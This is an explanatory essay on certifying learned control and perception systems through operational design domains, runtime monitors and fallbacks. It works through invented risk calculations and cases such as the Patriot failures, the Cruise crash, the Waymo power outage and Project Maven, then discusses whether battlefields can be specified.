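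The most valuable property of a fallback is that it doesn't depend on the conditions the model needs. For the invented runway model, the natural fallback is to abandon the approach and climb. A pilot can do this without seeing the runway, so it still works in the haze that makes the model fail.

A drone's ability to return to base may depend on the same conditions that made it turn back. Suppose strong wind forces a drone to turn back 6 km from its launch site, and the drone flies at 15 metres a second through the air. In still air, it would get back in under seven minutes. Against a headwind of 10 metres a second, the trip takes 20 minutes, so a drone with ten minutes of battery left cannot reach the site.

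Many systems therefore have several responses. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gave California regulators a report of an outside investigation that lists five "degraded states" for its cars (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest fault, a car finishes its shift. With a more serious one, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns for repair. If the fault threatens its ability to drive, it pulls over. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while avoiding junctions. If it loses that system entirely, it brakes to a stop in its lane.

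Each step down this list requires less working equipment and leaves the car in a worse place. The list ranks responses by how well the car can still drive, so it doesn't cover a car that works perfectly but shouldn't move.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A control model can sometimes have a fallback that engineers can verify by conventional means. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes such an arrangement for aircraft, called run-time assurance. A learned or otherwise complex controller flies the aircraft, a monitor checks the aircraft against a set of safety limits, and a switch passes control to a simpler recovery controller before the aircraft breaks one of them.

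Suppose a drone that can hover has a learned controller and must not cross the edge of its permitted airspace. Its recovery controller can only brake and hover. The system repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. Sensors that the learned controller cannot influence measure the distance x to the edge and the speed v towards it.
2. The learned controller proposes its next command.
3. The monitor calculates how much room the drone would need if it carried out that command and the recovery controller took over one step later:

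 s = v × (t + τ) + v² / 2a

Here t is the length of a step, τ is the delay before braking takes effect, and a is the deceleration the recovery controller can guarantee. If s is less than x, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it disconnects the learned controller and the drone brakes. The learned controller gets control back only when the drone is well clear of the edge or a person approves. Without this margin, control could pass back and forth several times a second.

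At 15 metres a second, with t = 0.1 seconds, τ = 0.4 seconds and a = 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres. The formula treats the speed as constant until braking starts, so a real monitor would add a little distance for a command that speeds the drone up. The switch has to act while recovery is still possible, because a monitor that waited until the drone reached the edge would detect the problem too late to prevent it.

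This helps certification considerably, because the drone stays inside the edge whatever the learned controller does, as long as the sensors, monitor, switch and recovery controller work. All four can be conventional components with written requirements, so engineers can apply the strictest assurance to them and less strict assurance to the network.

But the guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If a tailwind reduces the available deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres to stop, and it will overshoot by about 19 metres if the monitor is still set to 45. The recovery controller therefore has its own operational design domain, which must be wider than the learned controller's.

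Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter uses the same logic, with the human pilot in place of the learned controller. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear. The US Air Force has credited the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness and couldn't have responded to a warning.

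The designers had to prevent crashes without interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, so the system leaves the pilot in control until the last moment at which escape is still possible. Roughly calculated, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 150 metres of height if rolling level takes 1.5 seconds, then about another 140 metres in a 5 g pull-up. The manoeuvre therefore has to start at least 290 metres above the ground. At 60 degrees and the same speed, it has to start at about 770 metres.

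A backup controller that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground works unusually well because the ground does not move, the map exists before take-off, and climbing is nearly always safe. It cannot protect the aircraft from a new mast that is missing from the map. Perception models are harder to back up this way. If a model misses a pedestrian, a simple controller cannot find her and can only behave cautiously once another sensor reports an obstacle.

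### Adding up the risk

A certifier can combine the model, the monitor and the fallback in one estimate. Suppose each trip takes place entirely inside or entirely outside the domain. The chance of a serious failure on a trip is

R = P(in) × p_in + P(out) × [d × p_fallback + (1 − d) × p_out]

P(in) and P(out) are the shares of trips inside and outside the domain, and d is the chance that the monitor detects a departure. The other three terms are the chances of a serious failure inside the domain, during the fallback, and outside the domain when the monitor has not detected the departure.

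Take invented values of 0.05 for P(out), 0.001 for p_in, 0.3 for p_out, 0.9 for d and 0.01 for p_fallback:

R = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × [0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3] = 0.00095 + 0.00195 = 0.0029

Over 10,000 trips, this gives 29 serious failures. Only 9.5 of them happen inside the domain, where the developer gathered nearly all the evidence. Missed departures cause 15 and fallbacks cause 4.5, so two-thirds of the serious failures come from the 5% of trips outside the domain.

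| Change to the example | Total risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the failure rate inside the domain | 0.0024 | −16% |
| Detect 95% of departures instead of 90% | 0.0022 | −25% |
| Detect every departure | 0.00145 | −50% |
| Halve the failure rate of the fallback | 0.0027 | −8% |
| Let the fallback fail 10% of the time instead of 1% | 0.0070 | +140% |
| Spend 10% of trips outside the domain instead of 5% | 0.0048 | +66% |

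A modest improvement in detection would help this system more than another year spent improving the model inside its domain. The operator also has a lot of influence, because dispatchers can reduce P(out) by checking the forecast, without any change to the software.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which trigger the fallback on trips that didn't need it. Including them at the 5% rate from the earlier monitor example raises the total from 0.0029 to about 0.0033. If p_fallback is higher than p_out, better detection makes the system more dangerous, because each alarm replaces continuing the trip with a riskier manoeuvre.

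The numbers for conditions outside the domain are also the hardest to obtain, because p_out averages over everything the written domain leaves out. The formula is more useful for finding the weakest part of a safety case than for producing a figure that can be trusted to two digits.

### Dhahran, 1991

Two of the best-documented military cases involve the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. Its software contained no learned model, so the cases are evidence about written limits, monitors and fallbacks, but not about how neural networks behave.

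On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The designers expected the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected it to run for only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. At Dhahran, it had been running in one place for over 100 hours and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

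The computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted the count into a number with a fractional part, which its 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. The error grew the longer the computer ran, and it shifted the area in which the radar looked for the missile.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
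| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the search area had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours. The published distances don't quite match the speed GAO gives for the Scud, though the search area was in the wrong place either way. At 3,750 miles an hour, an error of 0.3433 seconds shifts the search area by about 575 metres. The published figure of 687 metres implies a missile about a fifth faster.

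The failed assumption was about running time, and nothing in the battery checked it. Israeli crews had recorded their systems' performance, and their data, which reached the Patriot project office on 11 February, showed a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown.

The project office corrected the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they didn't use the Israeli data to work out the limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

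Restarting the computer was a simple fallback that reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. A restart every four hours would have taken at most nine minutes a day, and the crews of the six batteries around Dhahran might have taken turns. But the crew had no figure for how long the system could run before it needed a restart, so they left the battery on, and it did not engage the Scud.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

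In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two of the 11 engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against real ballistic missiles.

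The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot missile system's operating philosophy, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions". The system was largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require, but over 30 days there were only nine missile engagements among about 41,000 coalition flights. The board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, though dividing the two figures gives nearly 4,600.

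Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low error rate for a classifier, about one in 20,000, but real missiles were so rare that these mistakes made up almost a fifth of the engagements. The same base-rate effect made most of the alarms false in the earlier monitor example, but here each false alarm could launch a missile.

Several other protections were weak. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", according to the Defense Science Board, as it had in many training exercises. Data from other radars often didn't reach the batteries. The board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its battalion headquarters.

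Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed the classification problem years earlier, when the system confused one kind of target with another. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover it. The assumption that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile therefore stayed in place, even though the tests had contradicted it.

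The human operators were the fallback, but they did not prevent the shootdowns. Army training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the machine, and operators trained to approve a system's answer add little protection when that answer is wrong. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had faded. Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did much of what the Army had taught them.

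The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors change the conditions the system operates in, so they could have helped without new software. More operator control will be harder to exercise in the future, because the board expected batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, leaving crews less time for each decision.

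### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake at 19.1 miles an hour and was still doing 18.6 when it hit her. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it began moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

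The car was on a city street, at night, below the speed limit, so it had not clearly left its domain. The collision triggered a fallback, which caused further harm.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise. The car's software chose its response partly by the location of the impact. A frontal impact with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. Just before the collision, the laser sensors involved in that decision had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot where it had stopped. Had either error not occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

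The assumption that the car had enough information about the collision to move safely was wrong. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so a check for broken parts would not have revealed the problem. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The car did detect abnormal motion in its own wheels. One spun at 3.8 seconds because her body was resisting the car's movement. By 5.8 seconds the mismatch between the wheels had put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Koopman notes that the "immediate stop" in Exponent's account was gradual, and that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel-slip monitor limited the injury by luck, since no part of the system had recognised that a person was under the car.

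Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move at all after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. He seems right, because a human fallback can't contribute to a decision that the software makes in a twentieth of a second, and a car that has stopped after a collision can usually wait. Staying put would sometimes be dangerous, for example if the car had stopped on tram tracks or caught fire, but a developer can list those exceptions.

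### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Up to 130,000 customers lost power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that some cars failed to enter junctions and others stopped in the middle of them, forcing other drivers to swerve.

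Dark traffic signals were a familiar condition. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

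The assumption about how many cars would need help at the same time was wrong. The company had set up the checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 remote workers each answer 120 requests an hour, or 2,400 in total. They can keep up if the cars send 2,000 requests an hour, but at 3,000 the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A small excess over capacity can therefore turn a pause of a few seconds into a blocked junction.

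The cars recognised the dark signals. The main weakness was the fallback, because every car depended on the same group of people. The risk formula does not account for this shared dependence if someone estimates p_fallback from single cars on ordinary days. The chance that a request goes unanswered is tiny when one signal fails but much higher when a third of the city loses power.

The loss of cellular service may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power outage also knocked out cellular networks, and that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the network failure and the backlog each contributed, and Waymo has an obvious interest in emphasizing the problem that a software update can fix.

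Stopping also had effects that no single car could take into account. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. The company finally suspended the service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to depots in waves. It has since started sending the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with dead signals more decisively, which should reduce requests for help in the next power cut. An earthquake that damages roads as well as signals would be a harder test, because the cars' requests for help would be justified.

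### When the system is a weapon

When a car's perception fails, parking is usually safer for everyone than driving on. Holding fire, by contrast, protects friendly aircraft and bystanders but may leave the people the weapon defends exposed to attack. At Dhahran, the battery did not engage the Scud, which killed 28 soldiers. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Holding fire throughout the 2003 campaign would have prevented both shootdowns, but it would also have let nine ballistic missiles continue towards areas the Patriots were there to protect.

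The safety case for a weapon therefore needs at least two values of p_fallback, one for bystanders and friendly forces and one for the defended unit. Suppose a battery has left its domain and has an unidentified track on its screen, with a probability q that the track is an attacking missile. If the battery holds fire, a missile will kill H people on average. If it fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft, F people will die. Assuming that its interceptor always hits, holding fire costs fewer lives when

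q × H < (1 − q) × F, so q < F / (F + H)

If H is 10 and the aircraft is a two-seat fighter, the battery should hold fire only if q is below about 17%. If the aircraft could be an airliner carrying 200 people, the battery should hold fire unless q is above 95%. The better response depends on who is in the aircraft and who is on the ground, and the developer can't know either when writing the fallback. Counting deaths is also too crude for the real decision, because the law of war protects civilians in ways it does not protect soldiers.

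The chance to abort after launch may be brief. An interceptor seconds from its target has little time to turn away, and a munition that destroys itself drops fragments on whatever is below. An attack drone that can circle has more time, but only until its fuel or battery runs low. If it returns, it may have to land near its crew with a live warhead.

The usual answer is to ask a person. Under US policy, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended should end it or seek further operator input. Seeking input requires a working communications link, and an opponent who jams satellite navigation may push the weapon outside its domain and cut its communications at the same time. The link's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to its reliability once the weapon has left its domain.

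In the earlier example, suppose the fallback is a handover to an operator, which fails 1% of the time when the link works. If the link is down in half of all departures and the system then continues as if it were still inside its domain, p_fallback rises from 0.01 to 0.155. The total risk rises from 0.0029 to 0.0094, even though the model and the monitor haven't changed. A developer who names an operator as the fallback therefore also has to specify what the weapon does when the operator can't be reached, and test that response with the link switched off.

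## Whether a battlefield can be specified tightly enough

Unlike rain or power cuts, an opponent in a contested environment reacts to the system. The opponent deliberately changes the conditions the system meets, and may choose a change because it makes the system fail. A developer can still write an operational design domain for a battlefield, but the value of an approval tied to it depends largely on which conditions the opponent controls.

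### Who controls each condition

The written domain of the small aircraft that detects vehicles lists eight attributes. The table groups these attributes by who controls them and adds some that the developer left out.

| Attribute | Mainly controlled by | What the developer can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, viewing angle | operator | flight software enforces the limits |
| Terrain (through the choice of area), time of flight (not in the original table) | operator | the mission plan fixes them |
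| Light, precipitation, ground cover | nature | weather and season records show how often each value occurs |
| Navigation-signal quality | opponent | tests against known kinds of jamming |
| Vehicle density | opponent and civilians | a rough estimate |
| Vehicle appearance, decoys, civilians close by (not in the original table) | opponent | tests against what opponents have done so far |

The operator's limits are the easiest to trust. If the model requires a distance of at most 675 metres, the flight software can reject any path that exceeds it, and engineers can verify that software by conventional means. A limit on area is weaker because enforcing it depends on the aircraft's estimate of its position. Suppose jamming blocks the satellite signal and the aircraft navigates by camera, with an error of up to 2% of the distance flown. After 5 kilometres it could be 100 metres off, so the software's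 boundary has to lie at least 100 metres inside the approved one.

Testers can sample the weather even though nobody can control it, because snow doesn't become more common when a model handles it badly. Suppose the model fails on 10% of flights over snow and 0.5% of other flights, and local records show snow on the ground on 8% to 25% of winter flying days. The overall failure rate should then be between about 1.3% and 2.9%, depending on the winter. But an opponent who chooses when to attack can wait for snow, and the failure rate during those attacks would be 10%.

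The developer also has to pick the training images, freeze the weights and run the tests before the opponent decides how to disguise a truck or where to park it. Every aircraft runs the same frozen model, so test results from one apply to the others, but a disguise that works once will probably keep working. The developer can retrain the model against a known disguise, but the opponent can then respond to the new version.

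Opponents also have limits. Decoys cost money, and a truck that stays under cover all day delivers nothing. These limits strongly affect which military systems a developer can specify.

### The average and the chosen worst case

Most tests estimate an average. If f(x) is the failure rate in condition x and P(x) is the share of flights in that condition, the average is

R_avg = Σ P(x) × f(x)

An opponent looks for the highest failure rate in A, the set of conditions they can bring about:

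R_worst = max f(x), for x in A

Suppose there are 100 equally common conditions. The model fails 0.5% of the time in 99 of them and 50% of the time in the other, perhaps when trucks are close to a certain kind of building. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00995, or about 1%. An opponent who can create the bad condition at will can raise it to 50%. The earlier bound on distribution shift doesn't help, because it allows a failure rate of almost 100%.

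Ordinary trials can easily miss a weakness like this if the condition is rare. Take a model that works perfectly except in a condition that occurs on one flight in a thousand, where it fails half the time. It has an 86% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. In 74% of such test programmes, the bad condition never comes up.

Testers need fairly few flights to find a serious weakness in a condition on their list. If the model fails half the time in that condition, five flights will produce at least one failure 97% of the time. Testing 100 conditions this way takes 500 flights, whereas showing separately that the model's failure rate is below 1% in each would take 29,900 flights without a failure. The harder problem is that an opponent may use a condition that isn't on the list.

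Testers can play the opponent and keep changing the scene until the model fails. This is probably the most useful kind of test for a military model, but it can't establish an upper limit on the worst-case failure rate. If the testers find a disguise that defeats the model 30% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least about 30%, and a cleverer opponent may find a better disguise.

An opponent can also change which model a developer should choose. Call the model with the 50% weakness A, and suppose model B fails 2% of the time in every condition. In an ordinary test, A fails about half as often as B. If an opponent can force the bad condition on more than about 2% of flights, B will fail less often, but a developer who selects models by average score will still choose A.

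### The risk estimate with an opponent

In the earlier risk estimate, which can stand for peacetime, 5% of trips took place outside the domain, the monitor detected 90% of departures, and the total risk was 0.0029. Suppose an opponent's actions put 40% of flights outside the domain and reduce detection to 60%, with the other values unchanged:

R = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × [0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3] = 0.0006 + 0.0504 = 0.051

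That is about 18 times the peacetime risk. Over 10,000 flights, it means 510 serious failures, of which 480 follow departures from the domain that the monitor missed. Only 6 happen inside the domain, so making the model perfect there would prevent only those 6.

| Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Peacetime example | 0.0029 |
| 60% detection, still 5% of flights outside the domain | 0.0073 |
| 40% of flights outside the domain, still 90% detection | 0.016 |
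| Both changes | 0.051 |
| Both changes, with the link to the operator down in half of all departures | 0.086 |
| 40% of flights outside the domain, all through departures the monitor misses | 0.121 |

The effects of the two changes multiply, because a departure does the most harm when nobody notices it. An opponent would aim for the conditions in the last row. The 60% detection rate is an average over many kinds of departure, and an opponent who learns which kinds the monitor misses has no reason to use the others.

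False alarms matter less here than in peacetime. If the monitor still raises a false alarm on 5% of flights inside the domain, about 89% of its alarms will be true. A crew would have good reason to believe an alarm, but on 1,600 of every 10,000 flights the aircraft would leave the domain without triggering one.

All these numbers are invented. The formula also treats P(out) and d as fixed properties of the system and its surroundings, but in a war both depend partly on how much an opponent gains by changing them.

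### An Air Force model in unfamiliar conditions

One of the few public results on a military model in new conditions comes from the US Air Force. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy was then about 25% on data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

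The 90% in the headline was the model's own confidence, not an earlier test score. The model was wrong about 75 times in 100, while a well-calibrated model with 90% confidence would be wrong about 10 times. A runtime monitor that relied on the confidence score would have let most of those errors through.

Simpson blamed the training data. The same article cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, as saying that such models are brittle because their training images often come from too few viewpoints and distances. Car companies can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every side, but Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph that way. Developers therefore generate synthetic images, and someone has to show that these resemble real ones.

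Simpson did not give the number of images, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, nobody can tell from his account which change made performance worse.

It is still useful, because the operator controls two of those three attributes. A written domain that named the sensor and limited the viewing angle would have excluded the second dataset before anyone ran the model. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can fail badly outside its training conditions, but no evidence that those conditions are impossible to write down.

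### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage with computer vision. Its early training footage came mostly from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%.

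In Ukraine in 2022, the models couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell damaged tanks, such as those with their turrets blown off, from intact ones, so analysts couldn't use them to judge whether a strike had worked. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores had fallen to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the US collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and contractors retrained the models.

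The causes fit the earlier table fairly well. American commanders chose to use the models in the Philippines, and the season brought the snow. A developer could have listed both. The turretless tanks are a less obvious case, because successful Ukrainian attacks produced them. A taxonomy of weather, terrain and vehicle types would probably omit battle damage, even though it is easy to predict in a war.

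None of these failures required an opponent trying to fool the model, so the results are weaker evidence about deliberate deception than people sometimes suggest. This also makes them more worrying, because an opponent who knows that a model does badly in snow or forest can simply operate there.

Retraining helped, but it complicates certifying a frozen model. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes contractors being asked to improve the models overnight. Nightly updates leave almost no time to gather evidence about each version, but the old version may be useless during any delay. Manson considers such a delay especially serious in the opening days of a war, before anyone has adapted the models to the local surroundings or the enemy's equipment.

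False detections are a problem as well as low detection scores. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. Suppose analysts search 100 square kilometres that contain 20 real vehicles, and the model finds 12 of them. At Maven's rate, it would also produce 1,000 false detections, so only about 1% of its detections would be real. An analyst who takes ten seconds to check each detection would need almost three hours for all of them.

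This is tolerable only because human analysts still review and validate the labels, a practice described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS also reports that the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That comparison measures how quickly people can process targets, not how often the models recognise a vehicle in snow today, so the figures from 2022 are best treated as a record of past performance.

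The published accounts also use "accuracy", "success rate" and "detection score" without defining them, so a fall from 70% to 30% may compare two different measures. Most of the public detail traces back to Manson's reporting. Her sources were close to the project, but articles that repeat her findings don't independently confirm them.

### Onboard models in 2025 and 2026

When a drone's link fails, no analyst can check its detections. Results from models that run on board therefore matter more for certification, but there are fewer such results.

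The US effort has concentrated on ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting large numbers of images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she says that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the model's tracking of a ship. A boat with several lenses would cope better, so changing the hardware is part of the solution.

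Bateman and Manson report that automatic target recognition hasn't succeeded on these drones. They explain that putting one model on many different drones proved difficult, software arrived late, and some manufacturers preferred their own models. These obstacles would exist even if the sea were perfectly predictable, so the failure doesn't by itself show that the domain was impossible to specify.

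During a US trial, an autonomous boat being towed out to sea accidentally switched into its self-driving mode. It turned, tipped the captain of the towing boat into the water and headed towards him. The incident had nothing to do with recognition. A developer can list being under tow as a condition, and a simple interlock can detect it, so this is about the most preventable kind of departure from an operational design domain.

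Ukraine has been the main test of navigation under jamming. One of the most visible responses there, now used on many drones, is a trailing fibre-optic cable, which gives the pilot a link that radio jamming can't cut and so avoids the need for autonomy. The cable puts the quality of the link under the operator's control instead of the opponent's. But it also limits where the drone can go, and Manson says planners don't expect it to work in a war over Taiwan, which is one reason the US wants drones that can find targets on their own.

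Other drones in Ukraine fly under a pilot's control until the final approach, then home in by camera on an object the pilot has picked. The model only has to follow that object for a few seconds, not identify it. That is a much smaller domain than "find the tanks in this valley", although smoke or a second, similar vehicle can still make the model lose its target. There are few reliable public figures on how often such drones hit the wrong thing. Their use shows that soldiers find them worthwhile, but a certifier would apply a different standard.

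The US has also tried early versions of two weapons in and around Ukraine: Goalkeeper, a drone that can circle before it attacks, and Whiplash, an explosive jet ski. The accounts give no hit rates or error rates for either.

### Limits narrow enough to hold

Some specialists believe that military systems can be bounded well enough if the bounds are narrow. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) set out such bounds in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Their measures include limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of use. They combine these with human supervision and steps to keep civilians out of the area, so they don't expect the limits to be enough on their own.

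The limit on duration gives the surroundings less time to change after the last check, though it does not help against a decoy that was already there. If civilian boats enter a patch of sea at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives is about 5% in half an hour and 91% in a day.

Defending a ship or base against missiles is the strongest example for this position. A missile that is going to hit a ship has to fly towards it, usually at high speed, and a radar can measure its direction and speed. The attacker can vary the route or add decoys, but can't slow the missile or send it elsewhere without weakening the attack. The set A introduced earlier is small here because the attacker's purpose limits it. By contrast, a truck carrying ammunition can look like any other truck and drive at the same speed, so its job places almost no limit on its appearance.

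Automatic systems have failed even in missile defence, the favourable case. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack on the US battleship *Missouri*, an automatic gun on a nearby American frigate fired at the cloud of metal strips that *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the battleship. In 2003, Patriot, another system built around fast, incoming targets, shot down friendly aircraft. In both cases, the condition that caused the failure came from the system's own side, so a domain for missile defence has to cover friendly aircraft and decoys as carefully as it covers the enemy.

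Bateman and Manson discuss a more ambitious version for a war at sea, in which commanders would declare a section of ocean a war zone, give civilian ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as hostile. A model would then only have to detect that something was there. Manson told Hendrix that officials accept more risk at sea because a weapon that misses usually hits water, whereas in a city it may hit civilians.

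This makes the weapon's recognition problem easier by passing part of it to a person. If 40 vessels remain in the zone and two are civilian, a weapon that attacks every vessel it detects will select a civilian target 5% of the time, however good its detector is. Safety then depends on whoever confirms that the area is clear, and that person has to check again whenever a fishing boat with a broken engine might still be inside. An opponent who wants civilians in the zone can also send them there.

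Narrow limits can work when the opponent can't change the important attributes without giving up the attack, or when someone can keep everyone else out of the area. Those conditions hold for some defensive systems and perhaps for parts of the open sea, but rarely for a model that has to recognise vehicles on land.

### The argument that war is too variable

Arthur Holland Michel (2021) makes the opposing case in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. He argues that military systems will encounter data their developers didn't anticipate, including data falsified by an opponent, and that testing can't remove that uncertainty. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington research institute, similarly describes armed drones working among civilians, friendly forces and varied terrain while adversaries try to deceive them.

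Experience in Ukraine supports much of this. Manson told Hendrix that nobody she had spoken to had foreseen drones flying on fibre-optic cables. A developer listing attributes before the war would have had little reason to include such cables, yet an aircraft built to detect vehicles might later have to work over ground covered in discarded cable. Even companies that sell autonomous systems accept part of the argument. Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift* that AI can't be tested exhaustively in every condition, and that "adversaries adapt".

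The argument is a good reason to reject the claim that a model will work throughout a war, but it doesn't prove, as its strictest supporters claim, that no part of a war can be specified. The Air Force model failed at a viewing angle that an operator could have avoided, and Maven's models failed in snow and jungle, which appear in any taxonomy. These models failed because their data left out known attributes, an omission that a developer can fix with ordinary care.

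The evidence from retraining is also mixed. Detection scores that recover after a few weeks suggest that the model lacked data and that the battlefield isn't too variable for recognition to work. But a developer who has to retrain after each surprise is working from an outdated description of the battlefield. Whether this is good enough depends on how fast the opponent adapts compared with how fast the developer can test, and public evidence gives no reliable figure for either.

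### A limit on use without a promised failure rate

A third view keeps the domain as a restriction on where people may use the system but no longer treats it as a guarantee of how well the system will perform there. This view seems to fit the evidence best, and it lets an authority make a different kind of claim about each group of attributes.

The authority can approve enforced limits on altitude, angle and area. For light and weather, it can approve a measured failure rate, with separate figures for conditions such as snow in case an opponent waits for them. For jamming, disguise and decoys, it can only record what testers tried, when, and the worst result they found.

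Military test ranges can supply some of that record. The National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021) says that operational tests should represent the physical conditions and threats a system could meet, and lists emulating those threats among the capabilities US ranges need. A company director quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems says that evaluations now include jammed and falsified satellite signals, and that Defense Department staff increasingly observe or run the tests. He sells autopilots, so he has a reason to describe the tests as demanding. A range can emulate only known threats, and its results become less useful as the opponent changes methods.

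The restriction would have worked well for the Air Force model, because it would have barred anyone from using the model with the second sensor. It would also have helped with Maven in the Philippines. It does less against disguise, because an aircraft can view a truck that an opponent has altered from the right height, in good light and inside the approved area, without crossing any limit in the table.

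The opponent can also exploit the restriction. If the aircraft returns to base whenever its position error exceeds 30 metres, jamming that causes such an error will send it home. That is probably the safest outcome for bystanders, but it lets the opponent stop the search without interfering with the model. If the developer raises the 30-metre limit to keep the aircraft flying, the aircraft will spend more time in conditions where its position, and therefore its area limit, is unreliable.

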